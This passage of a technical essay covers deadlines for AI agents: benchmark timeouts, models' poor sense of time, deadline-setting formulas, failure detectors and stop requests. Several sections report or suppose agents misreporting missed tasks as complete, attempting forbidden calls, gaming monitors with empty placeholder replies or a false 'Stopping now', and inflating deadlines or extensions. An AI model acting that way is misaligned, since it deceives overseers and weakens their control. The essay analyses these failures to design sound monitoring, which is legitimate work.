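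An agent that times out may have been slow or stuck, but the computer it was using may also have been slow to download a file, or the company serving the model may have been slow to answer. Telling these cases apart requires giving the agent more time on the same tasks, which researchers have done for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits. They report that removing the limits raised success rates by about 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gains in their tables range from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, and six of the 13 models gained less than five. Each success rate has a margin of error of about four or five points,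 so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from five tasks that agents repeatedly failed under the limits and solved reliably without them. At least some of those failures look like false alarms, but they can't all be attributed to the time limit because the experiment also removed the memory limit. For two of the five tasks, a separate audit of the benchmark raised the memory limit and left the time limit unchanged. The gain is therefore better read as an upper bound on how much the time limit reduced performance.

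Whether an agent met the time limit also depended on factors outside its control. Gupta and colleagues found in their logs that slow or failed calls to the model counted against the same limit as the work itself. When several tasks ran on one machine, they shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. The same agent could pass on a fast connection and time out on a slow one.

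In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the repaired version, more than half of all failed runs were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% to 68% across harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), although the models also differed between harnesses.

When some of the agents then got up to 32 times the normal time limit, few runs timed out, except with the smaller Qwen 3.5 models. So most of the runs that had timed out earlier would have ended on their own with enough time, and were not hangs. Even so, some tasks stayed unsolved at any limit.

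The longer limit also changed comparisons between agents. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another. With more time, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five, so the differences came mostly from speed rather than ability. Someone choosing a refund agent by how often it meets a tight deadline could also mistake speed for ability, though speed may be what the shop wants.

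Buchanan and colleagues also graded the state each agent left when its time ran out, and 11.8% of those timeouts passed. In these runs, the agent had finished the work before the deadline but had not yet stopped, perhaps because it was still checking the result. A monitor that counted every timeout as a failed task would have been wrong about them.

That figure depends on which runs the researchers counted. They excluded about 27% of the trials because of crashes, login failures and other infrastructure faults. They kept every run that ended in an agent timeout, but that label doesn't distinguish a slow agent from a slow model server.

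Timeouts account for an even larger share of failures on longer tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks with a 90-minute limit. In 79% of the unresolved runs (518 of 660), the agent was still working when its time ran out. The figure of 660 is puzzling, because the paper's totals for the whole benchmark imply 732 unresolved runs.

The grading gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, so it shows how far the timed-out runs had got. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. With most of the graded work still missing, a few more minutes would probably not have been enough for a typical run to finish. But Li and colleagues did not extend the limit, so they can't tell a slow agent that would have finished in three hours from one that was making no progress.

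The frequency of timeouts is also partly a result of how the benchmark was built. Its difficulty was adjusted by repeatedly running one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a 90-minute limit until the tasks were hard but solvable in principle. Runs with the model Hy3 averaged 176 minutes, so either the limit did not apply to them or the recorded time included something other than the agent's work.

More time would not have prevented every failure. Li and colleagues counted 124 runs in which the agent chose to stop before the limit without having solved the task. In 14 of them it had scored at least 0.75, and on one legal task seven different models stopped with about 20 minutes left. The agents stopped because they treated the task as finished.

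A timeout can be entirely the benchmark's fault. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and had people review the hardest tasks. Four of those tasks came from GAIA2, a benchmark in which simulated events occur while the agent works. The converted version never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. The runs did hang, so the timeouts were correct, but a reader of the results would have blamed the agent.

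Researchers have no common rule for assigning that blame. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, including those that the infrastructure caused, so that nobody can raise a score by excluding runs. Buchanan and colleagues leave out infrastructure failures when they analyse why agents fail. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues give agents eight hours to make a scientific program faster. They score timeouts that the agent caused but replace runs that stopped because the infrastructure or the model service failed. A shop that reports how often its agent confirms refunds on time must also decide how to treat hours when the email service was down.

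### Telling the agent about the deadline

In the runs described so far, the deadline was mostly used to judge the agent, but an agent that knows about a deadline can also try to meet it. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this in a further experiment, conducted on one day, with 56 placement runs on the standard prompt and 56 on a fuller one. The agent missed 23 deadlines with the standard prompt and 8 with the fuller one.

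Besides the deadline, however, the fuller prompt gave the exact target and the condition that the verifier would check, and it told the agent to keep checking until it succeeded or ran out of time. The errors suggest that most of the improvement came from stating the target. With the standard prompt, ten runs sent the file to the wrong place and 11 never started a transfer. With the fuller prompt, no runs sent it to the wrong place and five never started a transfer. If each of those errors caused one missed deadline, two misses had some other cause under the standard prompt and three did under the fuller one. Those other causes, which would include lateness itself, did not become rarer.

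The agents also reported their own failures unreliably. With the standard prompt, they reported all 23 missed placements as complete. With the fuller prompt, which explained exactly what "complete" meant, they still reported six of eight missed placements as complete. An agent's report that it has met a known deadline therefore needs the same independent check as any other report.

The agents were told to keep checking, but each had only eight rounds of tool calls, so an agent that checked quickly could use them all before 30 seconds had passed. Such agents need to pace their checks, which requires knowing how much time has gone by.

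### Agents without a clock

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes why tracking time is hard for a language model. The model does nothing between one input and the next, so when a tool result arrives, it can infer how long it waited only from a time written in the text or, very roughly, from the amount of text. A tool call that took 40 seconds and one that took half a second look the same to the model if neither result includes a time. The paper says that while the model is writing, it could in theory estimate the time from the number of tokens it has produced, but only if it knew its own speed and that speed were constant.

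Models are also poor at predicting how long they will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested models from four families on 68 tasks across four experiments. Before starting a task, the models overestimated its duration by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. In agent tasks with several steps, the estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. When misleading labels suggested which of two tasks was more complex, GPT-5, since superseded, picked the right order only 18% of the time.

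An agent with such a bias could easily misjudge a refund deadline. If it expects a message to take five minutes when it takes ten seconds, it may conclude at second 40 that a 60-second deadline can't be met and turn to other work. An estimate in minutes would be sensible for a person writing the same message. Garikaparthi suggests that the models have learned how long things take from their training text but have no experience of their own running time.

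Agents cope better with limits they can keep track of. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two agents negotiate a job offer with several terms under a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The experiment calculates elapsed time from message length, at 150 words a minute. With a limit on turns instead, the agents almost always reached a deal. With a limit in seconds, they often did substantially better when they could see the remaining time than when they were told the limit only once.

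The shop can use this result. The software around the agent has a record of when the refund went out, so it can add a line to each tool result with the number of seconds left to confirm the refund. This doesn't help while a tool call is still running.

Giving the agent the time of day may not be enough. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents work for as long as a user asks, notes in its review of earlier work that agents keep failing even with timestamps. One possible reason is that the agent still has to find the time of the refund in its transcript, calculate how many seconds remain, and judge whether they are enough. A countdown gives the remaining time, but the agent must still make that judgement, and its estimate may be wrong by a factor of five.

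An agent that ignores elapsed time can also meet a deadline but act on outdated information. *ChronoState* (2026), a paper on supplying a model with elapsed time outside its visible prompt, cites research on "temporally blind" agents, which overlook the real time between turns and so rely on old results for too long or repeat calls unnecessarily. Suppose the refund agent checks a payment, waits two hours for a supervisor and then confirms the refund without checking again. If the payment failed during the wait, the confirmation may be on time but wrong.

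Timely Machine, a study reviewed in *AgentTime*, trains models with a reward for using their whole time budget. This makes sense for a hard reasoning problem, where more thought may improve the answer. But a refund agent with the same habit would send its confirmation 59 seconds into a 60-second limit, where a small delay would make it miss the deadline.

### Rules that compete with the clock

A deadline may also lead an agent to break other rules. Suppose a shop requires its agent to check with the payment service before confirming a refund, and the check sometimes takes 70 seconds. If the deadline is 60 seconds, the agent must in those cases either skip the check or miss the deadline. If the shop measures only deadlines, the agent scores best by skipping the check. A more obedient agent would not solve this problem, because the requirements themselves conflict.

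In Orzechowski and colleagues' study, agents attempted 117 calls to operations outside the set they were supposed to use. In 64 of these, they tried to change the service's storage rules, which was another way to get a file placed. Software in front of the service blocked every one. The researchers did not compare such attempts under tight, loose and absent deadlines, so the study does not show whether time pressure makes them more common.

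It does support enforcing such rules separately from the deadline. Blocking can reliably stop a forbidden call, though it can't produce a confirmation in time. If the shop's software refuses any confirmation without a completed payment check, an agent that runs out of time before completing the check has to miss the deadline. The miss then appears in the log, where someone can see that the two rules conflict.

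### Meeting the deadline with an empty reply

An agent can also keep every rule and meet the deadline with a response that has no value. Suppose the monitor accepts any message that contains the order number as a confirmation. Two steps after the refund, the agent writes, "We are looking into order 4417 and will be in touch." The monitor records this as a confirmation and stops its counter, although the message doesn't say that the refund was made.

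The original requirement, "a confirmation eventually follows", could also be met with a placeholder, because it doesn't specify what a confirmation must contain. The deadline makes this weakness worse. It gives the agent a reason to send something before it has real news, whereas an agent without a deadline could wait. Once the placeholder stops the counter, no deadline applies to the real confirmation and the monitor no longer checks for it.

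None of the experiments described here measured how often agents send placeholders to meet a deadline. The nearest evidence is the six runs in which an agent knew the deadline and the condition, missed the deadline and still reported success. A monitor that relied on the agent's report would have accepted all six.

The remedy is to check the content of the response against something the agent doesn't control. For a refund, the monitor could require a delivered message whose order number and amount match a completed entry in the payment service's records. Orzechowski and colleagues note that counting bytes is easy, while comparing a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) gives stronger assurance but requires more access to the service. If the shop also wants customers to hear something quickly, it can make the placeholder a separate requirement with its own short deadline,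 so that sending it does not satisfy the requirement to confirm the refund.

Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Accelerate Bench*, where agents earn a higher score for a faster program and could save time by skipping part of the calculation. Their grader checks the complete output and, for some tasks, whether the program can resume from a saved state. They tested the grader on two tasks with 14 programs already known to be valid or invalid. It passed all the valid programs and failed all eight invalid ones, including four that had passed tests of their individual components but broke down in the full application.

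An agent told to stop can reply "Stopping now" while its script is still deleting files in the background. If that message counted as the response, the agent could meet any deadline the operator set. The monitor should check that the activity has ended, meaning that the agent has no running processes, pending tool calls or unfinished sub-tasks that it handed to other agents.

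## How should the deadline be set when the right wait depends on context?

As the file-transfer runs showed, a short deadline produces false alarms and a long one delays the discovery of hangs. An operator can't avoid both problems at once, but can estimate how much harm each one does.

### The cost of each mistake

Let T be the deadline and D the time a working agent takes to send its confirmation, which varies from refund to refund. When the agent is working, the false-alarm rate is P(D > T), the probability that a confirmation takes longer than T. A hang goes unnoticed until T has passed.

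To weigh these against each other, the shop has to estimate how often the agent hangs (h), what one false alarm costs (a), and what each second of an unnoticed hang costs (b). The average cost per refund is then:

$$C(T) = (1-h)\,a\,P(D>T) + h\,b\,T$$

A longer deadline lowers the first term and raises the second. Extending it by one second adds h·b, because every hang lasts a second longer, and subtracts (1 − h)·a times the chance that a healthy confirmation arrives in that second. The best deadline is where these two amounts are equal.

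Suppose that healthy confirmations take 10 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that in every second about 10% of those still outstanding arrive. Suppose also that a false alarm is as bad as a hang that goes unnoticed for a minute, so a = 60 and b = 1. For a mean of m seconds, the best deadline is:

$$T^* = m\,\ln\frac{(1-h)\,a}{h\,b\,m}$$

If 1% of refunds hang, the fraction is 594 and the best deadline is about 64 seconds. If 10% hang, the fraction is 54 and the best deadline is about 40 seconds. An agent that hangs more often should get less time, because it is more likely to have hung when it hasn't responded.

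| Deadline | Cost per refund if 1% hang | Cost per refund if 10% hang |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 40 seconds | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 64 seconds | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 120 seconds | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| 300 seconds | 3.0 | 30.0 |

With a reliable agent, a deadline that is too long does much less damage than one that is too short. At a 1% hang rate, a 120-second limit does less than twice the minimum damage, and a 20-second limit does eleven times as much. With the less reliable agent, 120 seconds is worse than 20.

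The cost estimates can be rough, because the best deadline depends on their logarithm. If a false alarm costs 6 instead of 60, the best deadline at a 1% hang rate falls from 64 seconds to 41. The shop can lower this cost itself by making the email service accept only one confirmation per order. A needless fallback then does little harm, so the deadline can be shorter.

In the formula, every second of a hang does the same harm. This is wrong if the harm comes all at once, for example when a customer gives up and disputes the payment with the bank. When that happens then matters more than the harm per second.

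### A few very long waits

The exponential distribution makes long waits rare. They are probably more common for an agent, since a run that needs a retry or a supervisor's approval can take many times as long as an ordinary one. A Pareto distribution is a common model of such waits. In the example below, no confirmation takes less than 3.3 seconds, and from then on each doubling of the time cuts the share of confirmations still outstanding by a factor of 2.8 (the exponent is 1.5). The mean is still 10 seconds.

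| Accepted false-alarm rate | Deadline with exponential waits | Deadline with Pareto waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 46 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 seconds | 333 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 seconds | 1,547 seconds |

A shop that knows only the average wait can therefore set a deadline that is off by a factor of five when it targets a rate of 1 in 1,000. A small sample may not reveal the error, because on average only one in 100 Pareto waits is longer than 72 seconds.

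After 60 seconds without a healthy confirmation, the expected further wait is still 10 seconds in the exponential case, but 120 seconds in the Pareto case. If the shop applies the 64-second deadline to Pareto waits, its false-alarm rate is seven times what it expected. For Pareto waits with a 1% hang rate, the cost formula gives a best deadline of 78 seconds, and nearly half of all alarms are still false.

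One response is to use a bound that holds for any shape of distribution. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, do this for programs that decide whether another program has crashed. For any D with mean E and variance V, and any t above the mean:

$$P(D>t) \le \frac{V}{V+(t-E)^2}$$

With a mean and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, as in the exponential example, the bound gives a deadline of about 326 seconds for a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The deadline would be 69 seconds if the distribution were known to be exponential, but the bound doesn't assume a shape. The bound doesn't apply to the Pareto example, whose variance is infinite. A finite set of records always has a finite variance, so a shop could apply the formula without noticing the problem.

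### False alarms over a whole run

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one refund can be large for a whole run. If each refund independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 refunds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a standard message, one customer in 100 gets a less personal email. If the monitor halts the agent, 63% of runs end early even though nothing was wrong. To reduce that to 5%, the shop needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000 per refund, which requires a deadline of 76 seconds with the exponential waits and about 520 seconds with the Pareto ones.

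The 63% figure is correct only if false alarms are independent. If they come mainly from hours when the email service is slow, they cluster, so fewer runs have any false alarms but the affected runs have many. Fewer runs are then halted by mistake, but every refund in a slow hour may trigger a fallback at the same moment, when the email service can least handle it.

### Timers that adjust themselves

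Network engineers have faced the same choice for decades. A program that sends data over the internet can't observe a loss, so it has to infer one when an acknowledgement takes too long. Allman (2020) concludes in *Requirements for Time-Based Loss Detection* that "no implementation suits all situations", because every such rule balances correctness against timeliness. Engineers usually compute the deadline from how long recent acknowledgements took.

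The standard example is the timer in TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. If no acknowledgement arrives before the timer runs out, the sender transmits the data again. Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, specify the calculation. The sender keeps a running average S of the round-trip time and a running average V of how far the measurements stray from S. The deadline is:

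$$T = S + 4V$$

The first measurement R sets S = R and V = R/2. After each later measurement R, V becomes three quarters of its old value plus a quarter of the distance between R and S. Then S becomes seven eighths of its old value plus an eighth of R.

If the shop used this rule for confirmations, and the first took 10 seconds, the deadline would be 30 seconds. A second 10-second confirmation would lower it to 25. If the third took 18 seconds, the deadline would return to about 30. The rule allows more time when waits are irregular, without anyone choosing a new number.

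The deadline can also become too strict. After eleven confirmations of exactly 10 seconds, it would be 11.1 seconds, and a 12-second confirmation would raise a false alarm. Paxson and colleagues guard against this by rounding any timer below one second up to one second. They note that research supports a large minimum to avoid needless retransmissions. A shop would need to set its own minimum.

Each time the timer expires, the sender doubles the deadline so that it doesn't keep adding traffic to a congested network. Unless the messages carry timestamps, it also ignores the round-trip time of any data it has sent twice, because it can't tell which copy was acknowledged. A shop that prompts the agent again after a missed deadline has the same problem, because the confirmation may come from the original attempt or from the reminder.

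### A level of suspicion instead of an alarm

A timer gives a yes-or-no answer, but the fallbacks available to the shop differ in cost. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replace the answer with a number that rises as the silence continues. The monitored program sends heartbeats, short messages at regular intervals that show it is still running. The detector estimates from recent heartbeats how likely it is that a heartbeat would come later than the current silence, and reports:

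$$\phi = -\log_{10} P(\text{the next heartbeat arrives later than now})$$

If an operator treats the program as crashed when ϕ reaches 1, the chance of a mistake is about 10%. At 2 it is about 1%, and at 3 about 0.1%. For the exponential confirmations above, ϕ would reach these values after 23, 46 and 69 seconds.

Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master program that distributes jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion it sends a worker no new jobs, at a moderate level it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level it removes the worker from its list. Similarly, after 23 seconds the shop could stop the agent from issuing new refunds, after 46 it could send the standard message, and after 69 it could open a case for staff. Each action has its own *a* in the cost formula, so each should have its own deadline.

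The percentages are only as accurate as the estimated distribution. Hayashibara and colleagues assumed that the intervals between heartbeats follow a normal distribution, then tested the detector by sending nearly six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week, about ten per second. About 0.4% never arrived, some of them lost in long bursts, the longest lasting about two minutes.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 clearly reduced mistakes, but a second large reduction came only between 8 and 12, where the detector began to tolerate a single lost heartbeat. By the formula, a threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in 100 million, but the normal distribution gave lost heartbeats almost no probability, even though they were common.

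Software still uses the method. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, describes the same formula in its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* and sends heartbeats every second by default. According to Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, when the network becomes slow or unreliable, a machine can stay silent for longer before it is suspected.

That behaviour works for detecting crashes, because a slow network doesn't mean a machine has failed, but not for a promise to customers, who don't care why the confirmation is late. Heartbeats also show only that a program is running, and an agent stuck in an endless loop can keep sending them.

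### Deadlines mined from recorded runs

A shop can compute a fixed deadline from its records instead of adjusting a timer continuously. This is called mining a requirement. A program measures the wait after every recorded refund, and the proposed deadline is the smallest k that covers all of the waits, or all but a small fraction of them.

If the deadline is the longest of n recorded waits and conditions stay the same, the chance that the next wait will exceed it is 1 in n + 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 999 recorded confirmations, the false-alarm rate for the next refund is therefore 1 in 1,000.

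TCP's initial timeout, used before the sender has measured any round-trip times, is an example of setting a deadline and checking the consequences. Paxson and colleagues lowered it from the traditional three seconds to one, citing a large study in which more than 97.5% of connections had a round trip of under a second. For the rest, the shorter timeout always causes an unnecessary retransmission during connection setup, so the sender goes back to three seconds for the data that follows.

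In tests of the change on recorded traffic from several networks, one deadline suited most of them. In most of the data sets, fewer than 0.1% of connections would have sent something needlessly. On a wireless campus network the figure was about 1.1%, over ten times as high, a difference attributed to radio delays.

The main danger of mining is that it turns the system's present behaviour into the requirement. Suppose a bug makes the agent send confirmations only once an hour. The records then contain waits of up to an hour, so the program proposes a deadline of an hour, though nobody has asked whether customers can wait that long. The monitor never reports a breach.

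A shop that keeps recalculating the deadline from recent waits can miss a gradual slowdown. Suppose waits are exponentially distributed, the average rises by 10% a month, and each month the shop sets the deadline that would have given a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 the month before. The alarm rate rises to about 2 in 1,000 and stays there, even though the average wait more than triples in a year.

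The deadline can also drift downward. If a fallback ends every wait that reaches the deadline, later records contain only shorter waits. Suppose a shop starts with a deadline of 46 seconds, so that 1% of its healthy confirmations are late. If it recomputes the same percentile from the remaining records, it will get 39 seconds, and then 35 the next time. At 35 seconds, the true false-alarm rate is 3%. To avoid this, the shop has to keep watching for the agent's own confirmation after the fallback has acted, and record how long it took.

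The records also contain hangs. A refund that was never confirmed would violate every finite deadline, so the program has to leave it out. If a staff member noticed the missing confirmation and wrote to the customer the next day, the record looks like a normal 20-hour wait. Someone has to separate these hangs from normal waits by hand, and when the cause is unclear, they have to guess how long is too long.

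### Starting from what people need

The deadline can instead be based on the needs of the person who is waiting. If customers begin to telephone after ten minutes without a message, that is a reason for a ten-minute deadline. Many deadlines are set at, say, 30 seconds only because the old system used that value, which doesn't justify them. TCP kept its three-second initial retransmission timeout until 2011, although networks had become faster since engineers chose it, as Paxson and colleagues note.

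Chen and colleagues show how to get from a need to a setting. They measure a failure detector by:

- detection time, from a crash until the detector permanently suspects the program;
- mistake recurrence time, from one wrong suspicion to the next;
- mistake duration, from a wrong suspicion until the detector corrects it.

An accuracy percentage can't replace the last two measures. A detector that alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 seconds of wrong suspicion is right 75% of the time, and so is one that alternates between 3 seconds and 1. But the second makes four times as many mistakes, which matters more than the percentage if every mistake halts an agent.

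In their example, the user needs to learn of a crash within 30 seconds. On average, the detector may make at most one mistake a month and must correct it within a minute. The network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. Their procedure sets a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, so three heartbeats have time to arrive before each check, and the detector makes a mistake only if all three are lost or late.

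The example suggests what to do when no single deadline gives both a fast alarm and few false ones. With one heartbeat before each check, a 1% loss rate would cause a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Requiring three missing heartbeats makes false alarms rare without lengthening the 30-second wait. A monitor could similarly track stages of a refund agent's work, such as a drafted message and a request accepted by the email service, and use the missing stages to judge whether the agent is stuck. The records of these stages have to come from the tools involved, because an agent can claim progress it hasn't made.

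The customers' need determines the longest acceptable wait, and the records show how often the agent will exceed it. If customers need an answer within 20 seconds and 1% of confirmations take more than 72 seconds, the shop has to make the agent faster, add a fallback or promise less. Moving the deadline to 72 seconds would reduce the alarms, but customers would still wait too long.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

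Regulators of automated driving have set a deadline tied to a fallback. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The version described here came into force in January 2023 and covers speeds up to 130 km/h.

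When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the car to a standstill. In the terms used for refunds, the demand is the trigger, the driver's takeover is the response, and the manoeuvre is the fallback.

| Situation | What the system must or may do |
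|---|---|
| The driver has been out of the seat for more than one second | Issue a transition demand |
| The driver seems unavailable | Warn at once, and issue a demand if the warning has continued for 15 seconds |
| The driver hasn't responded to a demand | Escalate the demand within 4 seconds of its start |
| The driver still hasn't responded | Start the manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand |
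| The car or the system has a severe failure | It may start the manoeuvre immediately |
| The system knows of an obstacle to its operation in advance, such as a motorway exit | Issue the demand early enough for the car to be stationary before that point if nobody takes over |

The ten seconds are a minimum, which keeps the system from stopping the car too soon when the driver is about to respond. Stopping then would be a false alarm. The regulation gives no number for the latest start. For a planned event, its location on the road sets the limit, and the designer calculates backward from it.

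At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking during the manoeuvre should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate takes about another 160 metres. If the car doesn't slow during those ten seconds, the system must issue the demand at least 520 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

This deadline is set by need and changes with the situation, since a severe failure can reduce the driver's ten seconds to nothing. The manufacturer has some freedom in how the system judges whether the driver is available, but must justify its approach with documented evidence that an independent technical service assesses. No measure of availability may rely on an interval longer than 30 seconds.

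### "Stop when told" in three situations

The right wait for an agent to stop depends on what the agent is doing when the request arrives.

When the agent is idle, waiting for a customer to write, stopping it immediately does no harm. The deadline only has to allow time for the stop request to reach the software, so one or two seconds may be enough.

Suppose the agent has asked the payment service to refund a customer 80 euros and is waiting for the reply. Shutting down the agent now wouldn't cancel the request. The customer may receive the money while the shop's records show no refund, and whoever takes over the case may pay again. If replies normally take five seconds, the agent, or a program that takes over from it, could have 30 seconds to receive and record the reply. If no reply has been recorded by then, the software should mark the payment as "unknown" and pass it to a person.

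Suppose a database migration, which moves data into a new structure, takes 40 minutes. Stopping it halfway may leave some orders in the old form and some in the new, so that neither version of the shop's software can read them all. Undoing the changes may take about as long as making them did. A 30-second deadline is therefore unsafe, but a 40-minute deadline would make the stop request nearly meaningless.

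The operator can reduce the conflict by splitting the requirement in two. The agent must stop starting new work within, say, one second of the request, and this limit can be the same in every situation. Work already under way has a separate limit that depends on the kind of work. The operator chooses this limit first, and the developers design the work to meet it. For the migration, they can process the orders in one-minute batches that each leave the database usable, so the agent can finish the current batch and stop within about a minute.

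The UN regulation makes a similar allowance. If the driver tries to switch the system off while it is braking or swerving to avoid a collision, the system may wait until the danger has passed. The regulation sets no limit in seconds, but a car can't brake for long before it stops. A migration has no such natural end, so a delay for one needs an explicit time limit.

Sometimes the operator sends the stop request because the migration is deleting orders that it should keep. Each further second then does more damage, so b in the formula is far higher than usual. The operator therefore needs a separate emergency stop that ignores the limits for work in progress, just as the regulation allows an immediate manoeuvre after a severe failure. The operator should choose between the two kinds of stop, because the agent may not recognise the damage it is causing.

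### Who decides how much time there is

An operator can fit deadlines to context in several ways, and each gives someone an opportunity to gain time they shouldn't have.

| Method | Advantage | Who could abuse it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| A table of deadlines by situation | Everyone knows the limits in advance | An agent that makes a simple case look like a slow one; an operator who adds a generous row after each breach |
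| A deadline set at the start of each task | It can reflect the size of the task | Whoever sets it: an agent or its supplier can ask for too much time, and a customer who gains from a breach can allow too little |
| A deadline that the agent may ask to extend | It can reflect what happens during the task | An agent that always asks; an approver who always agrees |

A table that lists a limit for each situation is the easiest to check. When the trigger occurs, the monitor looks up the situation and starts a counter with the corresponding limit. The requirement is still a safety property, since every trigger has a finite window. The weak point is deciding which row applies. If the agent reports its own situation, it can get more time by falsely reporting a migration. Even if the monitor reads the database log, the agent can keep a small migration open at all times to qualify for the longer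 limit. The operator can prevent this by restricting who may start a migration.

A table also needs a rule for situations nobody foresaw. The shortest deadline in the table is a reasonable default when the fallback does little harm, but it's dangerous when the fallback cuts off unfamiliar work.

A deadline set at the start can account for details that a table leaves out, such as the size of a file. In the file-transfer study by Orzechowski and colleagues, an operator used a template to set the condition and the deadline before the agent received the task, so the agent had no part in writing them. A language model that derived the condition and the deadline from the wording of the tasks matched the operator's version for all 112 goals. Those goals came from just two templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would handle requests that customers write freely.

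Letting the agent propose its own deadline would be risky even if the agent were honest. An agent that overestimates its running time, as Garikaparthi's models did, would propose a wait several times longer than necessary. A deadline fixed in advance also can't account for later events, such as a service that slows down during the task.

Extensions solve that problem, but unlimited extensions bring back "eventually". If the agent can always get another minute, no finite prefix of a run can show a violation, because a later extension could still make the wait acceptable. If the agent can get at most two 60-second extensions to a 60-second deadline, the requirement is a safety property again, with an effective limit of 180 seconds.

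A shop that lets its agent request extensions could follow the recovery program in the file-transfer study, which relied on logged evidence and kept the original breach in the record. The agent would have to ask before the deadline, and a program would check for progress that the agent can't fake, such as the number of orders already converted. The request should fail if the approver doesn't reply, since otherwise the agent would get an extension whenever the approver was away. The record should also count extensions, because an agent rewarded only for meeting deadlines would learn to ask for one every time.

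Adaptive timers are open to a slower form of the same abuse. Paxson and colleagues note that an attacker could lengthen TCP's timer by delaying packets, but they see little to gain from it, because anyone able to do that could usually make the packets disappear instead. That reasoning doesn't apply when the shop sets an agent's deadline from the agent's own past performance. The agent can then get a longer deadline just by being slow on ordinary days, without any single wait causing an alarm. A fixed upper limit based on the customers' needs prevents this, however the timer adapts below it.

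These rules should be strictest for stop requests. An agent that can extend its own deadline for stopping can postpone the stop, so only the operator should be able to grant more time. Even the exception in the UN regulation leaves the machine some discretion, because the system's own sensors determine whether a collision is imminent. The regulation limits that discretion by defining the danger as a collision that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid. An operator who lets an agent finish a payment or a batch before stopping needs an equally concrete definition of unfinished work, and a program other than the agent to apply it.

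## Can the deadline be left open or replaced?

An operator who can't justify any particular deadline may want to write the requirement without one. The shop could promise that the wait has a limit without saying what it is. It could also let a program find the limit by trial, or restrict the time between signs of progress instead of the time to completion.

### A limit without a number

The promise that some limit exists says that each run has a number k such that a confirmation follows every refund within k steps:

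$$\exists k:\ \Box(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{confirmation})$$

No finite log can refute a promise to confirm every refund within some unspecified limit. Any log of n entries, however many refunds it leaves unconfirmed, can be continued with a confirmation at every later step. No wait in the resulting trace is longer than n steps, so the promise holds with n as the limit. It is therefore a liveness property, just as "eventually" is.

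Requiring a fixed deadline of k steps, even with k left open, is still stronger than requiring confirmation "eventually". Suppose the agent confirms the first refund after one step, the second after two, the third after three, and so on forever. Every refund gets its confirmation, but no k works for all of them, because every refund after the kth waits more than k steps.

Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, study this idea for schedulers, the programs that divide a processor's time among tasks. The usual requirement, fairness, forbids a scheduler to ignore a task forever. But a fair scheduler may still make a task wait longer and longer, for one turn of another task, then two, then three, without limit. Finitary fairness prevents this by requiring every run to have some bound k, whose value is unknown, on how many times in a row the scheduler passes over a task. Alur and Henzinger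 argue that this stronger requirement excludes no real scheduler, because a program with finitely many states can't keep track of ever longer delays.

That argument doesn't cover programs that make random choices. A scheduler that chooses between two tasks by tossing a coin is fair with probability 1, as Alur and Henzinger note, but the probability that there is a limit on how long a task waits is 0. In an endless run, one task will at some point win more than k tosses in a row, whatever k is.

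An agent that chooses its actions partly at random has the same problem. If it has an even chance of confirming a refund at each step, it takes more than 60 steps only about once in 10¹⁸ refunds. Over an endless run, it still violates the requirement that some limit exists, while an agent that always takes exactly a million steps meets it.

A monitor can still track the longest wait so far, which, as *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* explains, rules out any claimed limit below it.

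### One limit for all runs

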